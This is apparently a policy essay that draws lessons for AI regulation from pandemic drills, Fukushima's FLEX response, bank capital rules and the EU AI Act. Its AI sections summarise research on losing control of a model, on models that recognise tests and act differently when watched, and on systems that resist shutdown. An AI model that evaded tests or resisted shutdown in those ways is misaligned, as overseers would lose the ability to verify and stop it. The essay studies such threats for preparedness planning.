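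Drills are cheap and useful, but somebody has to be responsible for acting on the results. In February 2016 British officials held Exercise Alice, which simulated a MERS outbreak in England, and participants asked how South Korea had handled a real one the year before. The exercise produced 12 actions, including a briefing paper on South Korea and a comparison of compulsory quarantine with voluntary isolation. The health department never assigned the actions to anyone, and it completed neither the briefing paper nor the comparison. Later that year more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, an influenza drill, which concluded that Britain's plans could not cope with a severe pandemic. The government set up a board in response, but it did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019.

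Sir Christopher Wormald, the health department's most senior official, told the inquiry that the department had been "overreliant on plans, period", and that it now thinks more about flexible capabilities. This is plausible, though officials who had neglected the plan for years had some reason to blame planning in general. Hallett would keep plans, and recommends considering a range of scenarios and working out the costs and side effects of possible measures beforehand. The former head of Britain's civil emergencies office said the office lacked the capacity to prepare multiple pandemic scenarios, so better plans would also have needed more staff.

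### South Korea after MERS

In 2015 one traveller brought MERS to South Korea and started an outbreak that infected 186 people. The death toll was 36 according to Lee (2020) in *Steering the Private Sector in COVID-19 Diagnostic Test Kit Development*, and 38 according to *The Evolution of Vigilance and Its Atrophy Preceding the COVID-19 Global Pandemic*. The government quarantined about 17,000 people, and critics faulted it for responding slowly.

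According to *Infectious disease-related laws*, South Korea's legal list of infectious diseases did not include MERS when doctors confirmed the first patients, and the health ministry added it only afterwards. This was only part of the problem, as government auditors also found that investigators had started tracing the infection late and stopped too early. Updating the list would have helped with the next MERS outbreak but not with a disease that nobody had yet identified.

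South Korea's later reforms went well beyond the list. Lee describes how a law revised in 2016 gave the disease control agency, the KCDC, more authority over regional governments, hospitals and companies. The budget for infectious diseases and quarantine rose from $58 million to $135 million in a year, with about half going to research and development, including work on test kits. The government also created an emergency procedure for approving new tests. *Experiences and Lessons Learned from COVID-19 Pandemic Management in South Korea* reports that approval could take one or two weeks instead of several months. It also describes a new operations centre that monitors infections day and night and regularly simulates outbreaks.

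When Covid-19 appeared, the KCDC invited about 20 biotechnology companies to a meeting, told them what it knew about the virus and promised fast approval. It had a prototype test a week later. Officials approved the first test on 4 February 2020, about two weeks after South Korea confirmed its first case on 20 January. (*COVID-19 in South Korea* dates the approval to 7 February.) They approved a second test on 12 February and two more by 27 February. More than 100 laboratories checked the kits' accuracy because the KCDC expected early versions to be poor. When a large outbreak began in Daegu later in February, the country had tests and companies to make them. Its laboratories were soon running 15,000 to 20,000 tests a day.

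The legal power to approve tests quickly was not enough by itself. Kim (2022), in *Biodefense and emergency use authorization*, notes that the United States also authorised its first Covid-19 test on 4 February, under a similar power, but then failed to test widely for weeks. Kim traces the difference to the disasters that led to each law. American officials designed their power after the anthrax letters of 2001, mainly to get medicines and vaccines to people after an attack, while South Korea designed its procedure to find infected people. Later, the United States authorised Covid-19 vaccines quickly while South Korea was slow. A simpler explanation for some of the American delay in testing is that the government's first test kits had a faulty component. But Kim's comparison suggests that emergency powers work best for the kind of emergency that prompted them, so an AI law passed just after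 an AI disaster may work less well against other kinds of failure.

South Korea was also somewhat lucky that, after it prepared for another outbreak like MERS, the next pandemic was caused by a coronavirus too. If it had been influenza, Britain's plan would have looked much better. According to *COVID-19 in South Korea*, many South Korean experts thought their country's preparations were insufficient, since the government had not built specialised hospitals for infectious diseases or made the KCDC independent of the health ministry. *The Evolution of Vigilance* adds that South Koreans remembered MERS and were already used to wearing masks, so fast testing does not fully explain the country's success. The reforms do seem to explain why testing started so fast.

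### Measuring preparedness

In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, and Johns Hopkins University published the first Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries out of 100 on their readiness for epidemics. The United States came first with 83.5 and Britain second with 77.9. South Korea was ninth. New Zealand, which had very few Covid-19 deaths in the first two years of the pandemic, was 35th with 54. Hallett thinks such assessments may have reassured the British government, which should have asked what it was prepared for.

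Crude comparisons of countries' index scores and Covid-19 outcomes can make preparation look less useful than it was, or even harmful. Rich countries tend to score well, but they also record more of their deaths and have older populations, and Covid-19 was much more dangerous to old people. In early comparisons, the index looked almost useless. Abbey and colleagues (2020), for example, found that it did not predict how well a group of mostly rich countries responded in the first months of the pandemic.

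Ledesma and colleagues (2023) tried to correct for these differences by using estimates of excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times, and adjusting for each country's age structure and income. After these corrections, countries with higher scores had lower mortality. Some of the researchers had worked on the index, which is a reason for caution but does not make the corrections wrong. The COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators (2022), however, studied 177 countries, also adjusting for age, and found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died. Infection rates were lower where people trusted their government and each other.

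The studies measure different outcomes, so both could be right. Preparedness as the index measures it may help somewhat on average, but the index was a poor guide to how the top-ranked countries would perform. One likely reason is that its compilers worked from published information. They could check whether a government had a plan or had held a drill, but could hardly tell whether it would act on the results. Britain had published its influenza strategy, for example, but not the unfinished work from Exercise Alice. A ranking of AI agencies by staff, budget and published plans would have the same weakness.

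### The wave at Fukushima

Engineers who design a nuclear power station have to decide how bad an accident it should survive. A *design-basis accident* is the worst event of a given kind that a plant is built to withstand, such as a break in its largest cooling pipe. Designers also assume a largest earthquake or flood, then show by calculation that the safety systems would keep the fuel cool. This gives engineers and inspectors something exact to check, but they learn little from it about what would happen in a worse event.

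The Tokyo Electric Power Company, which owned the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, had planned for a tsunami of about 6 metres. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the plant off from the grid. The running reactors shut down automatically and the emergency generators started, as designed. Less than an hour later, a wave of about 14 metres flooded the site, including the basements that housed most of the generators. Operators tried to power their instruments with car batteries and pump in water with fire engines, but the fuel in three reactors melted. A single surviving generator, which was on higher ground and did not need seawater for cooling, helped them keep control of two other reactors.

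In 2008 the company's own engineers had calculated that a wave of more than 15 metres was possible, but the company had not acted on the result. It could have built a higher wall, which would have protected the plant against a higher wave but not against a fire or a crashing aircraft.

### FLEX

After the accident, a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) task force looked for weaknesses in American plants. Its recommendations, listed by the National Academies, included strengthening every reactor's ability to cope with a station blackout, a loss of the alternating current that drives most of the reactor's pumps. This recommendation covered events both within and beyond the design basis.

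In March 2012 the NRC ordered plant owners to prepare for external events worse than those their plants were designed for. Nuclear Engineering International describes three phases of response. Operators first rely on installed equipment, such as batteries, then connect portable equipment stored on the site, and finally bring in supplies from elsewhere to keep going indefinitely. Throughout, they have to maintain or restore cooling of the reactor core and the spent fuel pool, as well as the containment (the structure that holds in radioactive material).

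The industry responded with a programme called FLEX. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, set out the details in its *Diverse and Flexible Coping Strategies (FLEX) Implementation Guide* (2012). Each plant bought portable pumps and generators. Pacilio (2016), then an executive at the power company Exelon, describes national response centres that store more equipment. The two centres, in Memphis and Phoenix, aim to reach any American plant within 24 hours. The NRC accepts the guide, with some clarifications, as a way to comply, and later turned its order into a general regulation.

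The idea predates Fukushima, because American power companies had to prepare for an airliner hitting a plant after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Upgrades to Backup Safety Systems Part of Fukushima Response* explains that the companies could not predict which equipment the impact would destroy. So they asked what they would need to cool the fuel if the installed systems were gone, and bought pumps, generators and batteries that they could store away from the plant.

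Planners can work out in advance how much water a reactor will need for emergency cooling, because the amount depends very little on whether a flood, a fire or an aircraft disabled the normal pumps. A shutdown stops the chain reaction within seconds, but radioactive material in the fuel keeps giving off heat. A day after shutdown, a reactor that normally produces 3,000 megawatts of heat still produces about half a percent of that, or 15 megawatts. Heating cold water and boiling it away absorbs about 2.6 megajoules per kilogram, so operators need to supply roughly 15 / 2.6, or about 6 kilograms of water a second. A fire engine can pump several times as much, provided that operators can lower the pressure in the reactor enough for the water to get in.

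The NRC's order specifies what owners must keep working, whatever the cause of an accident. It combines advantages of a specific rule and a general principle. An inspector can check whether a pump delivers enough water, which is much easier than judging whether a company took reasonable care, and the order still applies to accidents its drafters never imagined.

FLEX still requires guesswork, because the portable equipment has to survive whatever disabled the plant. Lochbaum (2014), an engineer and critic of the industry, told the NRC that a single event could disable a plant and also destroy the sheds where the equipment is stored. Suppose a tornado that cuts a plant's power has a one in ten chance of destroying any given shed. If the plant has two sheds, such a tornado would destroy both one time in a hundred if they were far enough apart for the risks to be independent, but nearly one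 time in ten if they stood side by side.

Lochbaum also complained that no regulations covered the equipment while it was in storage, and he wanted plants to have both high-pressure and low-pressure pumps. At the Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts, the plan assumed an emergency pump would draw water from a pool that helps protect the containment. The pump normally draws from elsewhere, so in a real accident the pool would fill more than the planners had allowed for. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Safety inFLEXibility* warns more generally that practice can differ a good deal from the plan. No American plant has had an accident like Fukushima's, so the case for FLEX rests on calculations and drills, and its strongest promoters also sell nuclear power. Still, the physics is well understood, and FLEX supplies the portable pumps and power that the operators at Fukushima lacked.

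Only part of a pandemic plan can be the same for every disease. Whatever the infection, health workers have to find infected people, keep them from infecting others and treat them. But a test for one virus does not detect another, and isolating patients does little against a disease that spreads through mosquitoes. Officials can build laboratories that adapt quickly, as South Korea did, but until they know how a disease spreads, they cannot calculate how many tests they will need.

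### Emergency functions for AI

The closest equivalents for AI are probably the abilities to shut a model down, secure its weights and cut off its network access. A company could use these whether the danger came from a flaw in the model's training, a malicious user or something nobody had thought of. Like the NRC, a legislature could require companies to have these abilities and prove it in regular tests, without listing the failures that might make them necessary.

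AI is easier to deal with than a nuclear reactor in one respect, because a model stops when it loses electricity, while a reactor can melt. But switching a system off does not always end the problem. Fukushima's reactors had shut down properly, and the damage came from the heat that remained. Similarly, a program that a model had already installed on someone else's computer would keep running after the company turned the model off.

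In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) examine how the US government would handle three hypothetical emergencies: a company loses control of a powerful model, a foreign state steals one, or a company publishes one that helps people make biological weapons. If a company loses control of a model, they want the government to stop its further development, secure its weights and bring together AI and security experts within 48 hours.

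Most of Wasil and colleagues' recommendations are meant to help the government learn of an AI emergency in time and know what to do. Officials would regularly interview employees of frontier developers, perhaps monthly, because researchers often notice a new capability before anyone else. Inspectors would work inside the companies, as the NRC's resident inspectors do at nuclear plants. Employees could also call a hotline whose staff can recognise an AI emergency. These channels matter more now than when they were proposed, because in January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirements in place at the time.

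Wasil and colleagues also worry that the government could mishandle a warning after receiving it. A junior official may not know whom to tell, and a senior one may not understand why an AI system that speeds up AI research could be a security problem. They recommend a dedicated preparedness office, clear responsibilities for each agency and regular drills. Winter and Bullock want roughly the same capacity, but Wasil and colleagues pay more attention to who should contact whom. Exercise Alice suggests that governments should also assign every action from a drill to a named official with a deadline.

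Wasil and colleagues also propose formal plans for specific scenarios, with triggers for using them. Their three scenarios, which they say are only illustrations, all involve one very capable model. Officials who rehearsed only these might be as poorly prepared for a different failure as Britain was for Covid-19. Surprise exercises, like those suggested for armies, would reduce this danger.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, focuses on what governments should do once an AI system is operating outside anyone's control. He separates accidents, such as many systems interacting faster than people can follow, from cases in which a system works against the people trying to stop it. For accidents he recommends circuit-breakers, which are automatic measures that officials set up in advance and can quickly reset, so that nobody has to decide in the moment whether the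 evidence is good enough. Stock exchanges use them to halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear plants have an automatic shutdown.

If a system resists, Gruetzemacher thinks officials need a series of increasingly drastic measures, with someone who has the authority to do so deliberately approving each one. They should not relax these measures until they have dealt with the threat, because doing so would put them back where they started. He says this requires the kind of legal authority governments use for national security, but does not settle who should hold it.

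His framework also depends on officials knowing which kind of incident they are facing, and he leaves detection and verification out of its scope. With an unknown failure, they may not know for days. If they assume it is an accident and reset a circuit-breaker too soon, they could make things worse. A safer default might be to let the automatic measure take effect at once but require a person to approve the restart.

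### Where AI differs from a reactor

Wasil and colleagues stress that nobody can take back a model's weights after a thief has copied them or a company has published them. FLEX helps after the first defences at a nuclear plant have failed, when an agency could still restore cooling within a day. Security for weights has to work before anything goes wrong, however, because afterwards there may be many copies in many countries and no single operator who can shut them all down. This is a strong reason to require good security early, even for people who would otherwise leave most rules until later.

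Unlike a reactor, an AI system might also behave differently when it can tell that people are testing it. The heat in a reactor's fuel falls along a curve that physicists can calculate, and a drill does not change it. In Wasil and colleagues' first scenario, the system can recognise tests, and scientists fear that this will make later results unreliable. A successful shutdown drill would then be weaker evidence than a successful pump test. Companies can partly compensate by placing the controls outside the model's reach, for instance in the supply of power and network connections, and by having people check that the controls work. It is uncertain how well this would work against a much more capable system.

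Batteries and other installed equipment give a nuclear plant's operators some hours before they need the portable pumps. An AI agency may have less time, particularly if it learns of a failure from the victim, as could easily have happened with Hugging Face in July 2026.

Nuclear engineers also agree on what they have to protect, whereas shutdown, security and disconnection cover only some of the ways AI could cause harm. These measures suit a failure caused by one identifiable model that a company still controls. They would help much less if millions of people slowly came to rely on bad medical advice, or if criminals used many ordinary models for fraud. For failures like these, an agency would first have to determine what it was trying to keep working, much as health officials do with a new disease.

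Using an emergency power may also do much more harm with AI. Pumping water into a reactor harms almost nobody outside the plant, while disconnecting a widely used model could stop work in hospitals, banks and power companies. Gruetzemacher therefore wants governments to prepare society for a shutdown, for example by protecting supplies of food, medicine and electricity. He expects officials to be more willing to order drastic measures if they know that the damage will be manageable. A hospital could start preparing by practising for a day without the model. Such preparation doesn't require predicting how AI will fail, and much of it would also help in a cyber-attack or a long power cut.

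## Bank regulation before and after 2008

Before the financial crisis of 2007–09, governments had regulated banks using most of the approaches discussed so far. American banks had to meet a simple limit on borrowing, and an international agreement called Basel II set out 347 pages of detailed requirements. Britain relied heavily on broad principles, while American examiners worked inside the largest banks and could demand changes. The crisis tested all of these approaches within about two years. A few economists, notably Raghuram Rajan in 2005, had described parts of the crisis beforehand, but hardly anyone with power took them seriously. The crisis was therefore an unknown failure mode, though closer to asbestos than to CFCs.

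### Two ways to measure a bank's cushion

A bank's *capital* is, roughly, the money its owners have put in or left in. The bank borrows the rest from depositors and other lenders. If its assets lose value, the owners bear the loss first, so capital protects the depositors and lenders whether the loss comes from bad mortgages, fraud or a fall in bond prices. Similarly, a nuclear plant's portable pumps are useful after either a flood or a fire.

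A *leverage ratio* divides a bank's capital by its total assets, while a *risk-weighted ratio* first scales each asset by its estimated risk. Under the first Basel agreement, of 1988, a business loan counted in full, most home mortgages counted at half their value, and the bonds of rich countries' governments did not count at all. Banks needed capital of at least 8% of the weighted total.

Suppose a bank has £50 billion in government bonds, £40 billion in mortgages and £10 billion in business loans, with risk weights of 0%, 50% and 100%. Its total assets are £100 billion, but its risk-weighted assets are only £30 billion. If it has £2.7 billion of capital, its risk-weighted ratio is 9%, which passes, but its leverage ratio is 2.7%, which would fail a 3% minimum. The regulator's estimate that mortgages are fairly safe matters a great deal, because a 7% fall in their value would wipe out the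 bank's capital.

A second bank might have £100 billion in business loans and £5 billion of capital. Both its ratios are 5%, so it passes the leverage test and fails the risk-weighted one.

### The dog and the frisbee

In August 2012 Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England gave a speech called *The dog and the frisbee*, written with his colleague Vasileios Madouros and published by the Bank for International Settlements. A dog can catch a frisbee without solving the equations of its flight, by running so that it sees the frisbee at a roughly constant angle. Haldane and Madouros argued that bank regulators had been doing the equivalent of solving the equations. The first Basel agreement was 30 pages long, and the documents for the third, in 2010, ran to 616. Since Basel II, banks had been able to use their own models to calculate many of the risk weights. For these models, a large bank might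 have to estimate several million parameters, often from less than 30 years of data.

To test whether this precision helped, Haldane and Madouros studied about 100 banks that each had over $100 billion in assets at the end of 2006. In the crisis, 37 of them failed, meaning they were wound up or needed government intervention. The pre-crisis risk-weighted ratios of failed and surviving banks did not differ by a statistically significant amount, but their leverage ratios did, by 1.2 percentage points on average. In a statistical model that included both ratios, only the leverage ratio helped predict failure.

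The result reversed for a sample of about 8,500 American banks, most of them small. Risk-weighted ratios predicted which banks would fail, while leverage ratios did so only weakly. Haldane and Madouros suggest that a small bank's risks may be simple enough for detailed weights to capture. But American banks already had to meet a leverage limit, which may have encouraged them to buy riskier assets.

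The argument for simple rules rests on statistics as well as on this one crisis. Aikman, Galesic and colleagues (2021), in *Taking uncertainty seriously*, explain it with a standard formula:

prediction error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is how far a method is wrong on average. Variance is how much its answers change with the particular data used, and noise is the error that no method can remove. A detailed model can fit almost any pattern, so its bias is low, but when data are scarce it also fits chance patterns in the sample, so its variance is high. A crude rule leaves out useful information, but its answers hardly change from one sample to the next, so it can have the smaller total error when there is little data.

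Haldane and Madouros showed how long this advantage can last by generating artificial market prices from a known formula and using models of varying complexity to forecast how much the prices would fluctuate. With less than about two years of data, a simple model beat even the correct formula, because forecasters still had to estimate the formula's parameters. The correct formula needed over 100,000 days of data, or about 400 years, to beat a much simpler model.

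This adds to Kaplow's comparison of the costs of writing and using rules and standards, because extra detail can make a rule less accurate as well as more expensive. It also gives a reason to prefer simple rules under deep uncertainty, although the forecasters in the experiment had an easier task than that. The formula behind the prices never changed, and everybody knew what they were trying to predict.

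### How well the simple rule holds up

Aikman and colleagues published a fuller version of the same research, so it is not an independent check. They studied 116 large banks in 25 countries, of which 42 failed, and looked for the cut-off on each of 11 measures that best separated failures from survivors. For the leverage ratio, it was 4.15%. A regulator using that cut-off would have caught 74% of the banks that failed and wrongly flagged 35% of those that survived, or about 31 correct warnings and 26 false ones. This was still among the best results for any single measure, and clearly better than the result for the risk-weighted ratio.

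The researchers chose the cut-off after they knew which banks had failed, so it would probably do worse in the next crisis. Their data also weaken the case against complexity, because at the end of 2006 banks still reported their ratios under the first Basel agreement, which had only a few categories of risk. The comparison shows that crude risk weights did badly, but it does not test the elaborate models of Basel II. The evidence against those models comes mainly from simulations. They did worst when extreme losses were common, except on the riskiest loans, where they did better than fixed weights.

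Aikman and colleagues also tried asking up to four simple questions about each bank. This method caught 82% of the failures but wrongly flagged half the survivors. The Swiss bank UBS, with a leverage ratio of only 1.7%, failed the first question. The American bank Wachovia passed because none of the four questions covered its large holdings of risky mortgages.

The most serious objection to a simple rule is that banks adapt to it. If a government limits only leverage, a bank needs as much capital for a safe bond as for a speculative loan, and the loan usually pays more. The bank can therefore replace safe bonds with speculative loans, taking much more risk without changing its leverage ratio. This is *Goodhart's law*, that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim at it. Among the large banks in the 2021 study, the leverage ratio predicted failure less well for the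 American banks, which had been subject to a leverage limit. Risk weights have the same problem. According to another BIS document, the first Basel agreement was thought to have encouraged banks to move risk into categories with low weights.

Haldane and Madouros proposed giving the two ratios equal standing, so that a bank that games one is more likely to fail the other. Basel III added a leverage ratio only as a backstop, with a minimum of 3%. Haldane and Madouros calculated that the largest banks would have needed more than 7% to be safe in the crisis, and that about 4% gave the best balance between missed failures and false alarms. Otherwise, regulators mostly added detail. According to an article from SUERF, a European association for research on money and finance, regulators made repairs after 2008 rule by rule, with a separate instrument for each problem. The evidence seems to support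 adding a simple minimum to the detailed rules more than scrapping them.

### Principles at the Financial Services Authority

Britain's main financial regulator at the time, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), had 11 broad principles for the firms it supervised. One required a firm to take reasonable care to organise its affairs responsibly, with adequate systems for managing risk, and another required it to maintain adequate financial resources. Some people now propose similar duties for AI companies. *Making a success of Principles-based regulation* (Black, Hopper and Band, 2007) described the FSA as leading the way in principles-based regulation, and the FSA was then planning to rely on principles even more.

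In September 2007, savers queued outside branches of Northern Rock, a mortgage bank that had borrowed most of its money from financial markets. When the markets stopped lending, the bank could not replace the money. Weeks earlier, the FSA had allowed it to use its own models under Basel II, which reduced the capital it had to hold, and the bank had announced a larger dividend.

*The Turner Review*, the FSA's own report of March 2009, found that its supervisors had mostly checked whether banks had the right committees, systems and reporting procedures, and had seldom asked whether a bank's business was too risky. When the FSA vetted candidates for senior risk management jobs, it looked for past dishonesty and left the bank to judge their technical skill. This approach rested on a belief that markets correct themselves and that a bank's board knows best how to run it. The FSA also failed at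 basic management of its own work on Northern Rock. Parliament's Treasury Committee concluded in *Banking Crisis* that the regulator had "failed dreadfully".

The FSA had no independent opinion on whether Northern Rock's resources were adequate, so in practice the bank decided what counted as adequate. Hector Sants, the FSA's chief executive, said in 2009 that principles do not work with people who have no principles. This puts too much of the blame on bankers' characters, because even an honest board could have believed that the bank's resources were adequate.

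The legal scholar Julia Black argued in *The rise, fall and fate of principles based regulation* (2010) that the failure of principles was more troubling than the failure of detailed rules. Supporters of flexible regulation had always expected detailed rules to fail, but principles were supposed to be the remedy. Black distinguishes several forms of principles-based regulation, including "formal" and "substantive" ones. Roughly, the formal kind puts principles in the rulebook and the substantive kind uses them in daily practice. The FSA's rulebook contained plenty of principles, but its daily practice relied on them much less.

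The FSA was also not a pure test of principles, because a detailed rulebook, Basel II, used up much of the capacity needed to apply them. According to the Turner Review, the limited attention the FSA gave to banks' soundness went overwhelmingly to Basel II, which absorbed large numbers of skilled staff at the FSA and the banks. This left too few people monitoring whether banks could keep borrowing, and Northern Rock failed because it could not.

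Much of the FSA's reform involved using more judgement, although some press articles, such as Professional Adviser's *FSA signals move away from principles approach*, expected the regulator to turn to rules. The FSA hired 280 people, promised to question banks' business models, and became more willing to raise an individual bank's capital requirement.

More supervisors would not necessarily have prevented the crisis. One American agency alone had over 30 examiners on site at a bank as large as Citibank, checking individual loan files. The FSA found that this approach had been no more successful than Britain's. Canada supervised banks much as Britain did and fared better, and the FSA suggested that Canada's leverage limit and mortgage rules may explain this. The FSA also counted Spain among the successes, but Spain needed European help to rescue its banks in 2012.

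### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which served mainly technology companies, grew from $71 billion in assets to over $211 billion between 2019 and 2021. It invested heavily in long-term, government-backed bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it was selling securities and wanted to raise capital. Depositors withdrew over $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March. California closed the bank that day.

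Neither capital ratio would have given much warning. The bank's leverage ratio was about 8% at the end of 2022, nearly twice the cut-off that worked best for 2006. The simple rule that did well in the 2008 crisis would therefore have missed this failure, which had a different cause. The bank's bonds had low risk weights because the borrowers were almost certain to pay, and it could leave most of the fall in the bonds' market value out of its regulatory capital.

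Its supervisors, however, had seen the problem. According to the *Key Takeaways* from the Federal Reserve's own review, examiners identified weaknesses in 2020, 2021 and 2022 in how the bank managed interest rate risk, but they issued no formal finding until November 2022. They then planned to lower the bank's rating, but the bank failed before they had finished. An enforcement agreement was also still in preparation, according to a legal summary on JD Supra.

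The Federal Reserve concluded that its supervisors deliberated too much and kept collecting evidence while they sought consensus. The team that took over in 2021 inherited good ratings from when the bank was smaller, which made a downgrade harder. Staff also felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof. Stricter standards would apply once the bank reached $100 billion in assets, and some staff held back as it approached that size because senior officials did not want them to apply those standards early. Between 2016 and 2022, the Federal Reserve lost 3% of its supervisory staff while the banking industry's assets grew by 37%, so each supervisor had about 41% more assets to watch.

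Oversight of the supervisors did not help much either. Officials in Washington rated the San Francisco office's supervision "Strong" or "Effective" every year from 2019 to 2022, and in 2022 they praised the new team's "superior ability".

Testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023) argues that supervisors were assertive enough, but about procedures instead of the risks that destroyed the bank. The Federal Reserve's own list of findings partly supports this. When the bank failed, it had 31 open findings, triple the average for its peers. At least a dozen concerned computer systems and data, and only one concerned interest rates. But six concerned the bank's ability to meet withdrawals, and supervisors had issued all six in November 2021, well over a year before the run. Supervisors therefore warned the bank in good time about one of its two fatal weaknesses, among many other warnings,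 but did not make it fix the problem.

The Federal Reserve was judging itself, and it attributed part of the failure to its former leaders' policies. Its *Preface* (2023) acknowledges that the reviewers had the benefit of hindsight and less than seven weeks to work. But the reviewers had not supervised the bank, and they published many confidential documents that outsiders could check. The Federal Reserve's inspector general separately found that the Federal Reserve had badly handled the bank's move to stricter supervision (Federal Reserve OIG, 2023).

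### Making supervisors act

The FSA and the Federal Reserve both had extensive information and legal powers, which is most of what Winter and Bullock want for AI. The FSA did not ask the right questions, and although the Federal Reserve's examiners asked some of them, nothing obliged anyone to act on the answers. At both agencies, doing nothing was the default, and an official who wanted to intervene had to persuade colleagues first.

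A legislature can change that default. Since 1991, American law has required regulators to act when a bank's capital falls below set levels, which is an if-then commitment. This requirement was never triggered at Silicon Valley Bank, because the bank's reported capital stayed above those levels until the end. A trigger based on the supervisors' own concerns might have worked better. For example, the law could require examiners who noted the same serious weakness two years running to issue an order or sign a written explanation of why they had not. At Silicon Valley Bank, this would have forced a decision on interest rate risk in 2021. An AI agency could adopt the same rule without knowing what its testers would find. But testers might respond by recording fewer concerns, so the agency would need to check their notes as well as their formal findings.

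Haldane and Madouros also propose fewer supervisors, with much more experience and a shorter rulebook. They admit this is difficult, because a systemic crisis may come only once or twice a century and most supervisors have not worked through one full financial cycle. An AI agency cannot hire anyone who has lived through a catastrophic AI failure.

### What banks have that AI companies lack

American banks have filed regular returns since the 1860s, and dozens of large banks failed in the crisis, so researchers could test 11 measures to see which distinguished the failed banks from the survivors. AI has no comparable record of serious failures. In one way this strengthens the argument for simple rules, since detailed models need even more data. But someone still has to choose what a simple rule should measure, and nobody can yet test the options against past failures.

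Banks also have balance sheets, which express very different activities in one unit, money. AI has no obvious equivalent. The computation used to train a model is about as easy to measure as a bank's total assets but only a rough proxy for risk. Insurance or money set aside for victims would be closer to bank capital, though it would cover only harm that money can repair.

A bank needs a licence to take deposits, so its regulator knows it exists and can close it within a day, as California did with Silicon Valley Bank. In most countries, a company can train a frontier model without asking for permission. Governments can also undo much of the damage from a bank failure. Two days after Silicon Valley Bank closed, the American authorities promised all its depositors would get their money back.

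## The EU AI Act and California's frontier AI laws

The first broad AI laws were written without an equivalent of a bank's balance sheet to measure, so the European Commission, which drafts laws for the European Union (EU), started with what an AI system is for. Its AI Act, proposed in April 2021, sorted uses by risk. It banned a few, such as social scoring by public authorities, and set detailed requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as deciding whom to hire or who gets a loan. Most other uses faced few duties or none.

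OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Its model had no single purpose, since it could draft a job advert, write malware or keep a lonely teenager company. National governments adopted their position on the Act six days after the release, according to European Sources Online, and the European Parliament adopted its own in June 2023. The two agreed in December 2023 on a text with a new chapter on general-purpose models. The Act appeared in the EU's official journal on 12 July 2024, 39 months after it was proposed. At the rate that LaForge and colleagues report, the computation used in training would have grown about 90-fold over those 39 months.

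The drafters had partly anticipated the problem. The governments' position already mentioned general-purpose AI, but left the Commission to work out the details later. The original list is still useful for the harms it covers, such as discrimination by hiring software, which can occur with or without chatbots.

Lawmakers added the chapter on general-purpose models last, but it took effect before most of the original draft, and companies have had duties under it since 2 August 2025. The high-risk requirements were due to start a year later, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments, postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The list of high-risk uses drafted in 2021 will therefore first bind companies more than six years later. The *Digital Omnibus* attributes the delay to late technical standards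 and to governments' slowness in setting up national authorities, so detailed rules needed administrative capacity too.

### Who can change which part

Some layers of the European system are much easier to change than others.

| Layer | Who can change it | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Articles, including definitions and bans | Parliament and national governments, on a proposal from the Commission | 39 months for the original Act, 8 for the 2026 amendments |
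| Technical annexes and the computing threshold | The Commission, unless Parliament or the governments object | Drafting time, then up to 3 months for objections, extendable to 6 |
| Status of a single model | The Commission | No fixed period |
| Code of Practice | Independent experts whom the Commission appoints | 9 months for the first version |

The EU amended the AI Act in eight months, which is fast for European legislation. The Commission proposed the amendments in November 2025, Parliament approved them on 16 June 2026, and the member governments followed on 29 June (European Union, 2026). They took effect on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties would have started. That deadline probably explains much of the speed, and the EU would not have such a deadline when responding to a new kind of failure.

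From 2 December 2026, the amendments also ban AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, or images of child abuse. Apps that undressed women in photographs had been public since 2019, so lawmakers had left a known hazard out of the 2024 Act. The ban is specific, but it applies a general principle to companies that did not intend their systems to make such images. Such a company breaks the ban only if the images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and it lacks reasonable safeguards.

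Under the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), the Commission can settle technical details through a *delegated act*, a regulation that takes effect unless Parliament or the Council, which represents the governments, objects. *Delegation of Power and Committee Procedure* also lets either of them revoke this power at any time. The Commission can use delegated acts to add high-risk uses, but only within eight areas listed in the Act, such as education and policing. Adding a harmful use in a ninth area would require new legislation. A general review of the Act is scheduled for August 2029.

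Winter and Bullock point out that some of the Act's central choices are fixed. For example, the strictest duties attach to models rather than to the companies that make them. Companies modify their models constantly, and it is often unclear whether the result is a new model with its own duties or a new version of the old one.

The European Commission can act fastest on a single model. Under the AI Act (European Union, 2024), it can designate a model as posing "systemic risk", either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The company can ask it to reconsider, but only after six months. Designation brings the model under the strictest duties but doesn't stop anyone from selling it.

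### Thresholds in operations and dollars

Most models that come under those duties do so because of how much computation was used to train them. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations such as multiplying two numbers). The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. It can then argue that its model is an exception.

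The computation threshold is a proxy for a definition that changes as AI improves. Systemic risk depends on "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so an older model can stop meeting the definition while its training computation stays the same. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would face the strict duties. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* in July 2025, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years. They asked the Commission to raise the threshold, make it easier to contest or add criteria based on what models can do. Officials who had to read reports on hundreds of models would have less time for the few that could do something new.

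A threshold based on training compute can also miss dangerous models. The European Union says thresholds should be "strong predictors" of how general, capable and risky a model is. But Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, notes that some recent gains came from letting models compute for longer when they answer, which a count of training operations leaves out. He recommends reviewing AI controls every three or six months. He synthesizes other people's reports and has not tested whether officials could keep up that pace.

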